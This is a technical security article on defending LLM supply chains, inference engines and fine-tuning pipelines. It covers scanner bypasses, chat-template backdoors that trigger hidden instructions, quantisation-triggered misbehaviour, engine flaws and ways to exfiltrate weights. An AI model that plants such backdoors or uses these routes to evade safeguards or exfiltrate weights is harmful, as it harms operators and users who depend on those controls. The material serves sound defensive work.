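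Researchers found six flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for saving smaller models, each of which let a model file run any code. The developers fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Language-model repositories also contain a configuration file that lists the classes the engine should create. A safe loader accepts only class names on its own fixed list and never searches the whole Python installation for a name from the file.

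### Chat templates are programs too

The template that marks each speaker's text is usually a small program written in Jinja2, with conditions and loops, and the engine runs it on every request. A safetensors repository keeps the template in the tokeniser's files or in a separate file. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, keeps it in the same file as the weights. GGUF is the most common format for quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

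A template can attack the machine or the model. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a Python package for using llama.cpp, ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run code on the host. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) counts seven known flaws of this kind in language-model software. Running templates in a restricted version of Jinja2 fixes them.

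That fix does not stop a template from adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models, so that a certain phrase in the user's message triggered an extra instruction. When the phrase was present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent on average, but they measured no loss of quality when it was absent. The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Filters that inspect the user's message can't catch the instruction either, because the template adds it separately.

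Templates are short enough to read and compare. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. An operator can take the template from the model's original developer, approve it once, and have the engine use that copy instead of the one in the download.

### Memory errors in the parser

GGUF files contain no pickle, but llama.cpp reads them with C++ code that must handle sizes set by whoever made the file. A common mistake in such code is integer overflow. Suppose a program stores a size in one byte, which holds values up to 255. If a file declares 20 items of 13 bytes each, the true size is 260, but the byte wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes of memory, copies in 260, and overwrites the memory that follows. An attacker who controls the overwritten data can sometimes take over the program.

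llama.cpp has made this mistake repeatedly, with larger numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an overflow in its GGUF parser in July 2025. The fix missed some places, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes a way around it that let a file write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of a buffer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes another overflow, in the function that calculates a tensor's size.

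Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, had a related flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), versions before 0.17.1 accepted GGUF files whose declared tensor sizes exceeded the file's length. While quantising such a model, Ollama read past the end of its buffer and saved that memory into the new model, which the attacker could send to an outside server. The stolen memory could include API keys and other users' conversations. Comparing the declared sizes with the file's length, as in the safetensors example, would have prevented this.

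*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), however, reports that feeding a GGUF parser more than 12 million altered inputs over 24 hours detected no memory errors. The test was short and can't rule out flaws that need an unusual combination of values. Operators should treat a GGUF file from a stranger like an image or video from a stranger, and open it with an up-to-date program that has little access to anything else.

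### Refusing pickle

The simplest defence is to refuse to load any pickle files, which is now easy for language models. Kellas and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all released their models in the safetensors format. But people who fine-tune these models often publish an extra pickle file that holds only the training settings. An inference engine doesn't need this file, so the operator can delete it.

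Pickle is still widespread elsewhere. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures suggest that most people publishing popular new models have moved to other formats. They don't show that the share among all popular repositories fell from 45 per cent to 9, because the second figure covers only new repositories and the old ones are still online.

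Operators should also check what the engine does when the safe files are missing. By default, vLLM looks for safetensors and falls back to PyTorch's format if it finds none. Setting it to accept only safetensors makes loading fail with an error instead.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader still follows a pickle's instructions but blocks any function not on an approved list. PyTorch has one, controlled by the weights_only setting, and has used it by default since version 2.6.

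INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a serious flaw in PyTorch's loader, disclosed in April 2025. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with the restricted-loading setting on. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, noted in an advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe. Users who had turned it on as a precaution were therefore still exposed. In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported new attacks that got past PyTorch's restricted loader, ten scanners and the checks on four model hubs.

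A short list also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 15.4 per cent contained a model PyTorch's loader would refuse. Some libraries respond by turning the restriction off. The text-analysis library flair, for example, does so whenever it loads one of its models, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

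Their own system, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which functions a model of the expected type needs, and blocks the rest. They tested it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) later ran more tools, including their own, ModelShield, on the same models. The table combines the two sets of results.

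| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One fixed list of approved functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A list of approved functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Scans for suspicious functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Scans for suspicious functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Scans for suspicious functions | 75 | 16 |
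| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful sequences of actions | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model and looks for a few suspicious actions | 44 | 0 |

The loaders caught every malicious model because they don't need to recognise an attack. Most of PickleBall's wrong rejections were image-recognition models, and both loaders accepted all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a text library. The scanners' scores are probably too high, since earlier scanning projects had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models. ModelShield's score is better than it looks, because 23 of the models it missed did only harmless things when they ran, such as printing a message.

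### Scanners

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners search pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and an attacker can test a file against the same scanner before uploading it. Published bypasses use a harmless-looking function that has the same effect as a listed one, or package the file so that the loader can open it but the scanner can't. Ali and Case tried 15 substitute functions, of which ModelScan detected 7 and PickleScan 11. None of the four scanners they tested detected all 29 published tricks in their trial.

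Scanners also flag harmless files. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Of the 8,859 pickles in their survey with a Hugging Face scan result, the site labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". With warnings on about a third of these files, people are likely to stop reading them. Another 685 pickles had no valid result, which a hurried user could mistake for a clean one.

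Newer scanners look at what a file does with a function as well as the function's name. DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, simulates the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones in a test its developers assembled themselves. Attackers have not yet had much time to study the scanner.

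Malicious uploads are rare. Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, and users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it. ModelScan caught 29 per cent of the 41, PickleScan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. The real total may be higher, because ModelShield can't detect code that stays dormant during the scan.

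Looser definitions give far larger numbers. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 Hugging Face models, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Most operators will never download a malicious model by accident, but a scanner's approval adds little protection if an attacker targets them. Scanners are more useful to hubs, which can remove crude malware before many people download it.

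### Converting a pickle in a throwaway machine

Sometimes the only available copy of a model is a pickle. The operator can load it with the restricted loader in a temporary virtual machine that has no network connection or credentials. The operator then saves the weights as safetensors, copies out only that file and deletes the machine. If malware in the pickle gets past the loader, it has no credentials to steal and no network connection to use. A container provides weaker isolation because it shares the host's kernel.

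Malware that controls the temporary machine can still write anything to the output file. The operator therefore can't assume that the converted weights match the originals, and the program that opens the file next should check it as strictly as any other download. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted file, so the operator has to sign it and record which pickle it came from.

### What a safe format cannot prevent

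A file that cannot run code can still contain a model trained to misbehave. The adapter that emailed confidential drug research to a stranger was an ordinary file of weights. Fogel and colleagues describe earlier work in which fine-tuning made a model respond to a certain topic as though an attacker had added text to the prompt. The effect resembles that of a malicious template, but an operator can't read weights the way they can read a template.

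Testers should run the same quantised file that users will get, because an attacker can make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents an attack that does this by exploiting the rounding in GGUF quantisation.

A model can also be trained to write malicious programs. If the harness runs programs that the model writes, it can run this malicious code even when the loader has no flaw.

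### Deciding how to load a downloaded model

Suppose a company wants to serve a fine-tuned model from a public hub. The repository contains safetensors files, a configuration file, tokeniser files, a template, two Python files and a small pickle file. The company can work through four decisions.

1. **Which format?** Keep the safetensors files, delete the pickle, and set the engine to refuse other formats. If the weights came only as a pickle, the company should look for a safetensors version from the same publisher, and convert the pickle in a throwaway machine if there is none.
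2. **Which signer?** Check the signature, or at least the digests, against the publisher the company meant to trust. For GGUF this often means a stranger, because volunteers make most of the quantised files. A company that needs GGUF can download the original developer's safetensors and convert them itself with llama.cpp's tools.
3. **Which extra code?** See whether the engine already supports the model's design. If so, delete the Python files and leave trust_remote_code off. If not, an engineer should read the files and copy the approved version into the company's own image, so that the engine never fetches code from the hub. The setting alone is not enough, since two of vLLM's model files once ignored it. The engineer should also compare the template with the original developer's and account for every difference.
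4. **Which environment for the first load?** Use a temporary virtual machine with a fully patched engine, no network connection, no credentials and no customer data. Run the test prompts there, and investigate any attempt to start another program or open a connection.

If the model passes, the company should record the digest of every file it kept and allow production servers to load only those files.

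## Confining the inference engine

An approved engine running an approved model still reads text from strangers, and a bug in the engine can let an attacker take control of it through that text. What the attacker can do next depends on what the operator allows the engine to access.

NEAR AI (2026), which sells private access to open models, lost data this way on 8 November 2026, when an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers. The engine ran inside a TEE, which shields data from the machine's operator but not from an attacker inside the engine, so the attacker could have read requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker obtained account details for about 100 users from an internal system, and chat histories, settings and logs from an older deployment of 18 AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang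 RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), the company has not published the flaw's CVE number or the affected versions, so other SGLang operators can't easily tell whether they have the same flaw.

No sandbox could have protected users' requests, because the engine has to read them. A sandbox might have prevented the later losses, though NEAR AI has not described the attacker's route. An engine never needs to contact an account database, so a network rule can block such connections.

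### What an engine needs

*Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment, modelled on common industry practice, in which the engine has very few privileges. It reads weights and settings from a read-only file system, uses the GPU, and accepts requests from the harness. It can write only to a small scratch space for compiled GPU kernels, and it cannot start a connection to another machine.

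Neither vLLM nor llama.cpp imposes these limits on itself. In August 2026, vLLM's code installed no system-call filter, entered no restricted environment and set no firewall rules. Radway and colleagues also showed that a model's own output can be hostile input to its engine, so the engine needs confining even if every user is trustworthy.

Operators can confine an inference engine with four main settings. The user account determines which files the process can open, and read-only mounts stop it from changing those files. A system-call filter limits what the process can request from the kernel. Linux offers more than 300 system calls, and a program has to make one for nearly anything outside its own memory. A network policy lists the machines the process may exchange data with.

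| Process | What it needs | User and devices | Files | System-call filter | Network policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Request text, tokeniser, template | Own unprivileged account, no GPU | Read-only program and tokeniser files, no weights | Container default, plus a block on debugging other processes | Accept connections from the harness, open them only to the engine core |
| Engine core | Token numbers, records of the KV cache | Own unprivileged account, no GPU | Read-only program and model settings | Same | API server and its own workers only |
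| GPU worker, one per GPU | Weights, adapters, GPU | Own unprivileged account, one GPU | Read-only weights, one small writable directory for kernels | Same, but it must allow commands to the GPU driver | None on a single machine, otherwise only the other workers |
| Coordinator, if the server runs several copies of the model | The load on each copy | Own unprivileged account, no GPU | Read-only program files | Same | API servers and engine cores only |

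An ordinary vLLM installation can't reach this ideal because its processes share one container and one account, which need the combined privileges of every row. The first row is the easiest to separate. vLLM can run its API server on one machine and its engine on others, a feature meant for large clusters. An operator can use it to put the API server in a container with no GPU and no weights, but must then isolate the network that carries messages between the server and the engine. Separating the engine core from its workers would probably require changes to vLLM, since the core starts the workers and Radway and colleagues note that they exchange data through shared memory.

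The weakest entry in the table is the directory where the worker can both write and run code. An operator can remove this directory by compiling the kernels during the build.

Some of these settings fail silently. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software does not enforce it. It applies no system-call filter unless someone configures one, and by default it gives every container a credential for Kubernetes itself, which an engine does not need. According to the vLLM project, PyTorch opens a coordination service that listens on every network interface, even on a single machine. The operator should therefore test the settings from inside the container by trying to overwrite a weights file and to contact an outside server, both of which should fail.

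Image links complicate the ban on outgoing connections, because the API server normally downloads any picture linked in a prompt. SC Media's *LMDeploy vulnerability exploited, highlighting AI infrastructure risks* covers a 2026 flaw in another open-source engine, LMDeploy, which fetched such links without checking whether they pointed to internal addresses. Attackers exploited the flaw, which gave access to internal networks and the cloud's metadata service. An operator can avoid this problem by requiring customers to upload images instead of linking to them, or by having a separate program with no access to the internal network download them.

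### The rule of two

Web browsers have the same basic problem as engines. They use large, fast programs to process data from strangers. Chromium's developers follow a "rule of two", which concerns three dangerous properties of code:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It is in a language without memory safety, such as C or C++.
- It runs with high privilege.

Code may have any two of these properties but not all three. If it has all three, developers can rewrite it in a safer language, move it into a sandbox, or accept input only from a source they trust.

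llama.cpp's server breaks the rule whenever it serves strangers from an ordinary user account. It is a C++ program, and it can open everything the account can. A sandbox is the only quick remedy, because a public service can't choose its users and nobody is going to rewrite llama.cpp in a week.

vLLM looks safer because most of it is in Python, which is memory-safe, but it depends on C and C++ libraries to decode images and video. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes the result. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to make memory errors harder to exploit, and this leak reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could then use an overflow in the decoder for JPEG 2000 images to run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical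 because the attacker needs no login and no action by a user. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed it. Under the rule of two, the decoder belongs in a process of its own that can do nothing except take in a file and return pixels.

Most browsers ran as a single process until 2008, when Google launched Chrome, which displayed web pages in sandboxed processes and handled files and the network in a separate, privileged process. In 2018, Chrome also began to put different websites in different processes, which used 10 to 13 per cent more memory. Among inference engines, llama.cpp still runs as a single process, while vLLM uses separate processes but doesn't sandbox them.

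When a program is split, the privileged process must also treat every message from the sandboxed process as hostile. In Chrome, an attacker may control a page's process and could leave the sandbox if the privileged process trusted its messages. Several inference engines had this flaw, and the rule of two would not have caught it because the faulty code was in Python.

### ShadowMQ

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, reported nearly identical flaws in engines from different organisations. It called the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, a library that many engines use to send messages between processes.

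ZeroMQ's Python library has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. Pickle lets whoever sends the message run code on the receiving machine, which is tolerable if only trusted processes can connect. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack used the function on a network connection that required no login, so anyone who could reach the port could take over the server.

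They then found the pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, where developers had copied it with other code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The projects responded in different ways.

| Project | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
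| vLLM | Left the flaw in its old engine, which was already off by default, and relied on the new one | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Kept pickle but added a check that the sender knows a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact format that holds only data | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

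Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but OSV records it as deliberately left unfixed, so anyone who had turned the old engine back on was still exposed.

Meta's and Modular's fixes are better than NVIDIA's for an operator who wants to confine each process. NVIDIA's secret key blocks outsiders, but an attacker who takes over one of the engine's processes also gets the key and can use pickle to take over the others. With the JSON or msgpack that Meta and Modular use, the same attacker can send only data. The receiver may still mishandle the data, but it no longer runs code just because a message contains it.

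Oligo also scanned the internet and found thousands of open ZeroMQ connections, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. The scan identified ZeroMQ by its opening bytes, which don't reveal whether the program behind it uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown.

### More engine flaws in 2026

The pattern continued after it was publicised. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported two more cases in optional parts of SGLang, which version 0.5.10 fixed. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published in July, described an unpatched case in another optional part. SGLang's developers had started moving to msgpack, but the setting that permits pickle between processes was still on by default.

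Other projects had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) reports it in KTransformers, where the vulnerable port listened on every network interface. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* reports it in AITER, a library for AMD's GPUs, where one message could run code on every worker that received it. LMDeploy used the function that Oligo had warned about. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy checked each message's type only after unpacking it, when the attacker's code had already run.

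The table's settings would have limited the damage from a flaw in LMCache, which stores KV caches for engines such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that LMCache's standalone server unpacked pickled messages from anyone who could connect, and that no fix existed when the flaw became public on 7 October. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. But LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes opens it to every network interface, and its official containers run it as root, which gives an attacker the highest privileges in the container. A network policy would have kept most attackers out, and running the server under an ordinary account would have limited what the rest could do.

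Some of the year's flaws did not involve pickle. In late July, CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang at once, again without patches. One disclosed API keys. Another let a remote attacker use two open paths to make the engine send out all its weights if the server had no API key configured. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a memory error in llama.cpp's optional server for spreading a model across several machines. The error scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and the fix came out on 24 November, two days before disclosure.

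Most of these flaws were in internal connections or optional features, which outsiders should never be able to reach. An operator who turned off unused features and allowed connections only from the harness would have blocked most of the attacks without knowing about the flaws. The vLLM image flaw is an exception, because the hostile image arrives in an ordinary request.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

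An attacker who controls the engine will next target the machine it runs on. The main ways to protect that machine differ in what the attacker has to break to reach it.

In a container, the engine makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel, and the filter blocks only some of them.

gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, puts a program called the Sentry between the container and the kernel. The Sentry is written in Go, a memory-safe language, and carries out most system calls itself. It makes its own calls to the host's kernel when it needs to, but a strict filter limits which ones, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still faces a small part of the kernel. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of a 2022 Linux flaw, CVE-2022-0185. A program in gVisor can't reach the flawed code, because the Sentry handles the relevant calls, and the filter would stop a compromised Sentry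 from reaching it either.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. An attacker inside one can look for flaws only in the hypervisor and in the few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card, that connect the microVM to its host.

| Option | What the attacker faces | GPU support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and GPU driver | Broad | Almost none |
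| gVisor | The Sentry, then a few host system calls, but also the host's GPU driver | Selected NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions | Slower system calls, little effect on GPU work |
| MicroVM with its own GPU | The virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor and the GPU hardware | Depends on the hypervisor | An entire GPU for each virtual machine, more memory, slower start |

Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of the three for language models. gVisor's developers call its effect on GPU work "negligible" but give no figures. Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested gVisor without a GPU in 2019 and found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file could take 216 times as long. gVisor has changed a lot since then. An inference engine also opens few files and spends most of its time waiting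 for the GPU, so its slowdown should be much smaller, and most noticeable during loading.

Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, which they wrote to run short cloud jobs in microVMs, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. Those figures don't apply to inference. Firecracker launched without GPU support, so operators who need a GPU have generally used larger hypervisors such as QEMU. Attaching a GPU also forces the host to reserve all of the virtual machine's memory in advance. Operators choosing between these options should measure loading time and tokens per second on the model they plan to run.

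### How GPU access weakens isolation

All of these barriers work by narrowing the connection between the engine and the host, and a GPU widens it again.

The first reason is NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the host's kernel and takes the commands an engine sends to control its GPU. These commands are complicated, and a mistake in how the driver handles one can give an attacker control of the kernel. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* lists four NVIDIA modules that a typical host loads, including one that manages displays, even though inference servers have no displays. NVIDIA now publishes the source of a version of these modules, the one gVisor supports, although Edera, which sells a competing form of isolation, calls all four closed-source.

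gVisor gives little protection here. It checks that each type of command is on an approved list, copies the command's contents and passes it to the host's driver. A flaw in a blocked command is out of reach, but a flaw in a permitted one is as dangerous as in a container. gVisor also doesn't check which areas of memory a program tells the GPU to use. Its developers therefore tell users to update NVIDIA's drivers promptly. This can be awkward, because gVisor works only with driver versions it recognises, so a user may have to wait for gVisor to support the new driver.

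Programs that share a GPU can also leak data through its memory. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed that one program could read data that another had left in part of a GPU's memory. On one AMD GPU, they could recover about 181 megabytes for each question put to a model running in llama.cpp, enough to reconstruct the answer. GPUs from several manufacturers had this flaw, but NVIDIA's did not. In *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for its gVisor service, Google Cloud advises against letting sandboxed programs take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can be split into partitions with separate memory, but programs in different partitions still depend on the same driver.

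An operator can avoid sharing the driver by assigning a whole GPU to one virtual machine. As Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains, the host then doesn't use its own driver for that GPU, and the software inside the virtual machine controls the hardware directly. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw gains control of only the virtual machine's kernel. In Docker's product, this feature is experimental and requires a GPU that nothing else is using. The host must also restrict which memory the GPU can access, and must reset the GPU before another customer gets it.

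Operators also weaken isolation to get GPUs working. Docker's "privileged" mode turns off the system-call filter and gives a container access to every device on the host. Operators often turn it on to get rid of an error about a GPU or a fast network card, then leave it on. They should instead list the specific devices the container needs. Instructions for running vLLM also often give its container access to the host's shared memory, when a large enough private area would work.

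### A flaw in the tool that attaches GPUs

In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use to connect containers to GPUs. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *NVIDIAScape* that it scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and let a malicious container take full control of its host.

Before a container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host to make the GPU's driver available inside the container. The helper took some of its settings from the container's image, so whoever made the image could cause the helper to load code from it and run that code as root. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz had found a similar one, CVE-2024-0132, the year before.

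None of the restrictions in the vLLM table would have helped, because they apply to processes inside the container and the helper ran outside it. A firewall would not have helped either, since the attack came in with the image. A company that runs only its own images could best protect itself by checking their signatures. A cloud provider that runs its customers' images can't do that, so one customer could have used the flaw to reach the data and models of all the others on the same machine.

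Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. If each customer's containers had run in a separate virtual machine, along with the toolkit, the attacker would have gained control only of a machine holding the attacker's own data. gVisor would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because one of the standard ways to use it with a GPU starts with NVIDIA's toolkit.

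### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so it can prevent the theft of a large model even if an attacker gets through every other defence. At a limit of 1 megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to copy out, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a normal speed in a data centre.

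A capable attacker could shorten the 93 days. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the model to a quarter of its size, usually with only a modest loss of quality, and the smaller copy would take 23 days to send. An attacker who controlled 100 servers, each limited to 1 megabit a second, could send a different part of the model from each and extract the full terabyte in 22 hours. The limit should therefore apply to the combined traffic of all servers that hold the same weights.

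The limit also has to be high enough for the service to work. Suppose a server generates 5,000 tokens a second for all its users. At about 4 bytes each, the text needs only 0.16 megabits a second. But engines usually send each token in a separate message with a lot of added formatting. If each message takes 200 bytes, the server needs 8 megabits a second, and a limit that high would let a terabyte out in under 12 days. Combining several tokens in each message lets the operator set a much lower limit.

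In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits among more than 100 security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

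RAND's suggested bandwidth limit for researchers is over 1,000 times stricter than 1 megabit a second, which is too low for a busy public service. Any such limit only delays an attacker, so somebody has to investigate the alarms. The limit should run on separate network equipment, because an attacker with root access to the server could remove a limit set there. It does almost nothing to protect prompts, passwords and keys.

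### Layers that fail together

Defenders often assess layers of defense as though they were independent. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of defeating the container's restrictions and a 0.1 chance of defeating the system-call filter. If the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

But the same kernel enforces both layers. Suppose there is also a 0.05 chance that the attacker knows a kernel flaw that defeats them together. The chance of getting through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, about six times the 0.01 chance without such a flaw. Adding a third layer of the same quality on the same kernel only reduces the total to 0.051. Keeping two layers but halving the 0.05 chance, for example by blocking more system calls, reduces it to 0.035.

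These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The calculation is still a good reason not to count a container and its filter as the two independent layers that RAND requires at level 3. A virtual machine is a better second layer because a flaw in its own kernel doesn't compromise the host's kernel. With gVisor, the host's GPU driver remains a shared weakness, however good the rest of the sandbox is.

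For each pair of layers, the operator should look for a single event that would defeat both, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. In many companies, one administrator's password gives control of the containers, the network policy and the egress limit.

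## Confining fine-tuning jobs and admitting their results

A fine-tuning job is harder to confine than an inference engine. An operator can make the engine almost read-only because it runs the same program for months and sends out only answers. A fine-tuning job reads the same base weights, but it also has to write a large file that other people will trust as a model. Researchers may edit the job's code several times a day, so nobody can approve each version as they would an engine. Some jobs also run programs that score the model's answers, or simulated tasks in which the job executes code the model writes.

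The damage from a compromised fine-tuning job also lasts longer than the damage from a compromised engine, which lets an attacker read conversations until somebody notices. An attacker who takes over a fine-tuning job can change how the model treats every later user, even after the operator has wiped the compromised machine.

### What the customer brings

The isolation that a fine-tuning service needs depends on what its customers may upload.

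The safest fine-tuning services accept only data from customers. OpenAI's customers, for example, submit data and can use the tuned model only through OpenAI's API (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026). The provider's own program does the training, so customers run no code and have no direct access to the weights. An attacker can still target the parser that reads the upload, so the parser should run in a sandbox if it handles images or documents. For training settings, the service should accept only numbers and names from a fixed list.

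Other services also accept a grader, a program that scores the model's answers so that training can make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is untrusted code that runs thousands of times on unpredictable text. But it doesn't need the model's weights, a GPU or a network connection, so the provider can run it in a microVM that receives an answer and returns a number. If the task is to write a program, that program should run in a separate microVM. Otherwise it could read the grader's answer key or overwrite the scoring code.

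A few services run the customer's whole training program. That program must be able to read the base weights, and no sandbox can stop it from copying them into its output. The best remaining control is a limit on the size of the output. If each job could output only 35 megabytes, the size of the malicious adapter that Red Hat built, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 28,600 jobs, but a customer who can download a complete fine-tuned model needs only one. Providers should therefore offer this service only for weights that the customer is allowed to have. Keeping the output on the provider's servers helps, but RAND warned that free control over the training objective could be enough to reconstruct the weights.

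| Customer supplies | What the customer's code can access | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Nothing, because the provider's program does the training | A separate job and output directory for each customer, and a sandboxed parser |
| Data and a grader | One answer at a time, plus the customer's own answer key | The same, plus a microVM for the grader with no GPU, weights or network |
| A whole training program | Base weights, data and GPUs | A virtual machine with whole GPUs and its own storage, and no network beyond the job |

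### A pipeline with few privileges

A company can limit what a compromised job achieves by splitting the work among several services, in this order:

1. An intake service fetches the base weights, data, training code and libraries, checks the digests of whatever the company has already approved, and puts everything in read-only storage. The job then has nothing to download.
2. The scheduler starts the job under its own account, with its GPUs, that read-only storage and one empty output directory. The directory has a size limit. The network lets the job reach only its own other machines and, if it has one, the grader.
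3. The job trains the model and writes its results. It has no signing key and no access to the storage from which engines load models.
4. When the job ends, the scheduler makes the output directory read-only and deletes the job's machine.
5. An admission service copies out only the files it expects, such as safetensors weights and a short settings file, and checks their sizes and shapes.
6. A testing service loads the result in a sandbox and runs the company's tests on it.
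7. A signing service records the digests of the base, data, code, settings, output and test results. If the tests passed and a second person approves, it signs the record.
8. A promotion service copies the signed files to the serving storage, where engines refuse anything without a valid signature.

Researchers will object most to the ban on outgoing connections, because they like to watch a job's progress on an outside website. The job can write its measurements to the output directory instead, and a separate program can forward them. That program should forward only numbers, because a log line could contain a customer's training example.

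The pipeline records the training code without requiring anyone to approve it first. This is a compromise, but people would probably soon abandon a rule that every experiment needs a review. The company can reserve the full review for code that trains models it intends to release.

### Two flaws in fine-tuning software

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53002* describes a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, an open-source fine-tuning tool, that became public in June 2025. The tool's web interface lets users enter an adapter's location. For some kinds of training, the tool downloaded an extra file from that location on Hugging Face and opened it as a pickle, without PyTorch's restricted loader. An attacker who could reach the interface could therefore run any code on the machine. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-53002* rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10 and lists version 0.9.4 as the first fixed version.

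In the pipeline above, the download would have failed. If the attacker had got the file past the intake service, the malicious code would have run inside the job. It could have read that job's data and weights, but it could not have sent them to an outside server, altered the base weights or signed anything. It could still have put a back door in the adapter, which only the tests could then have caught.

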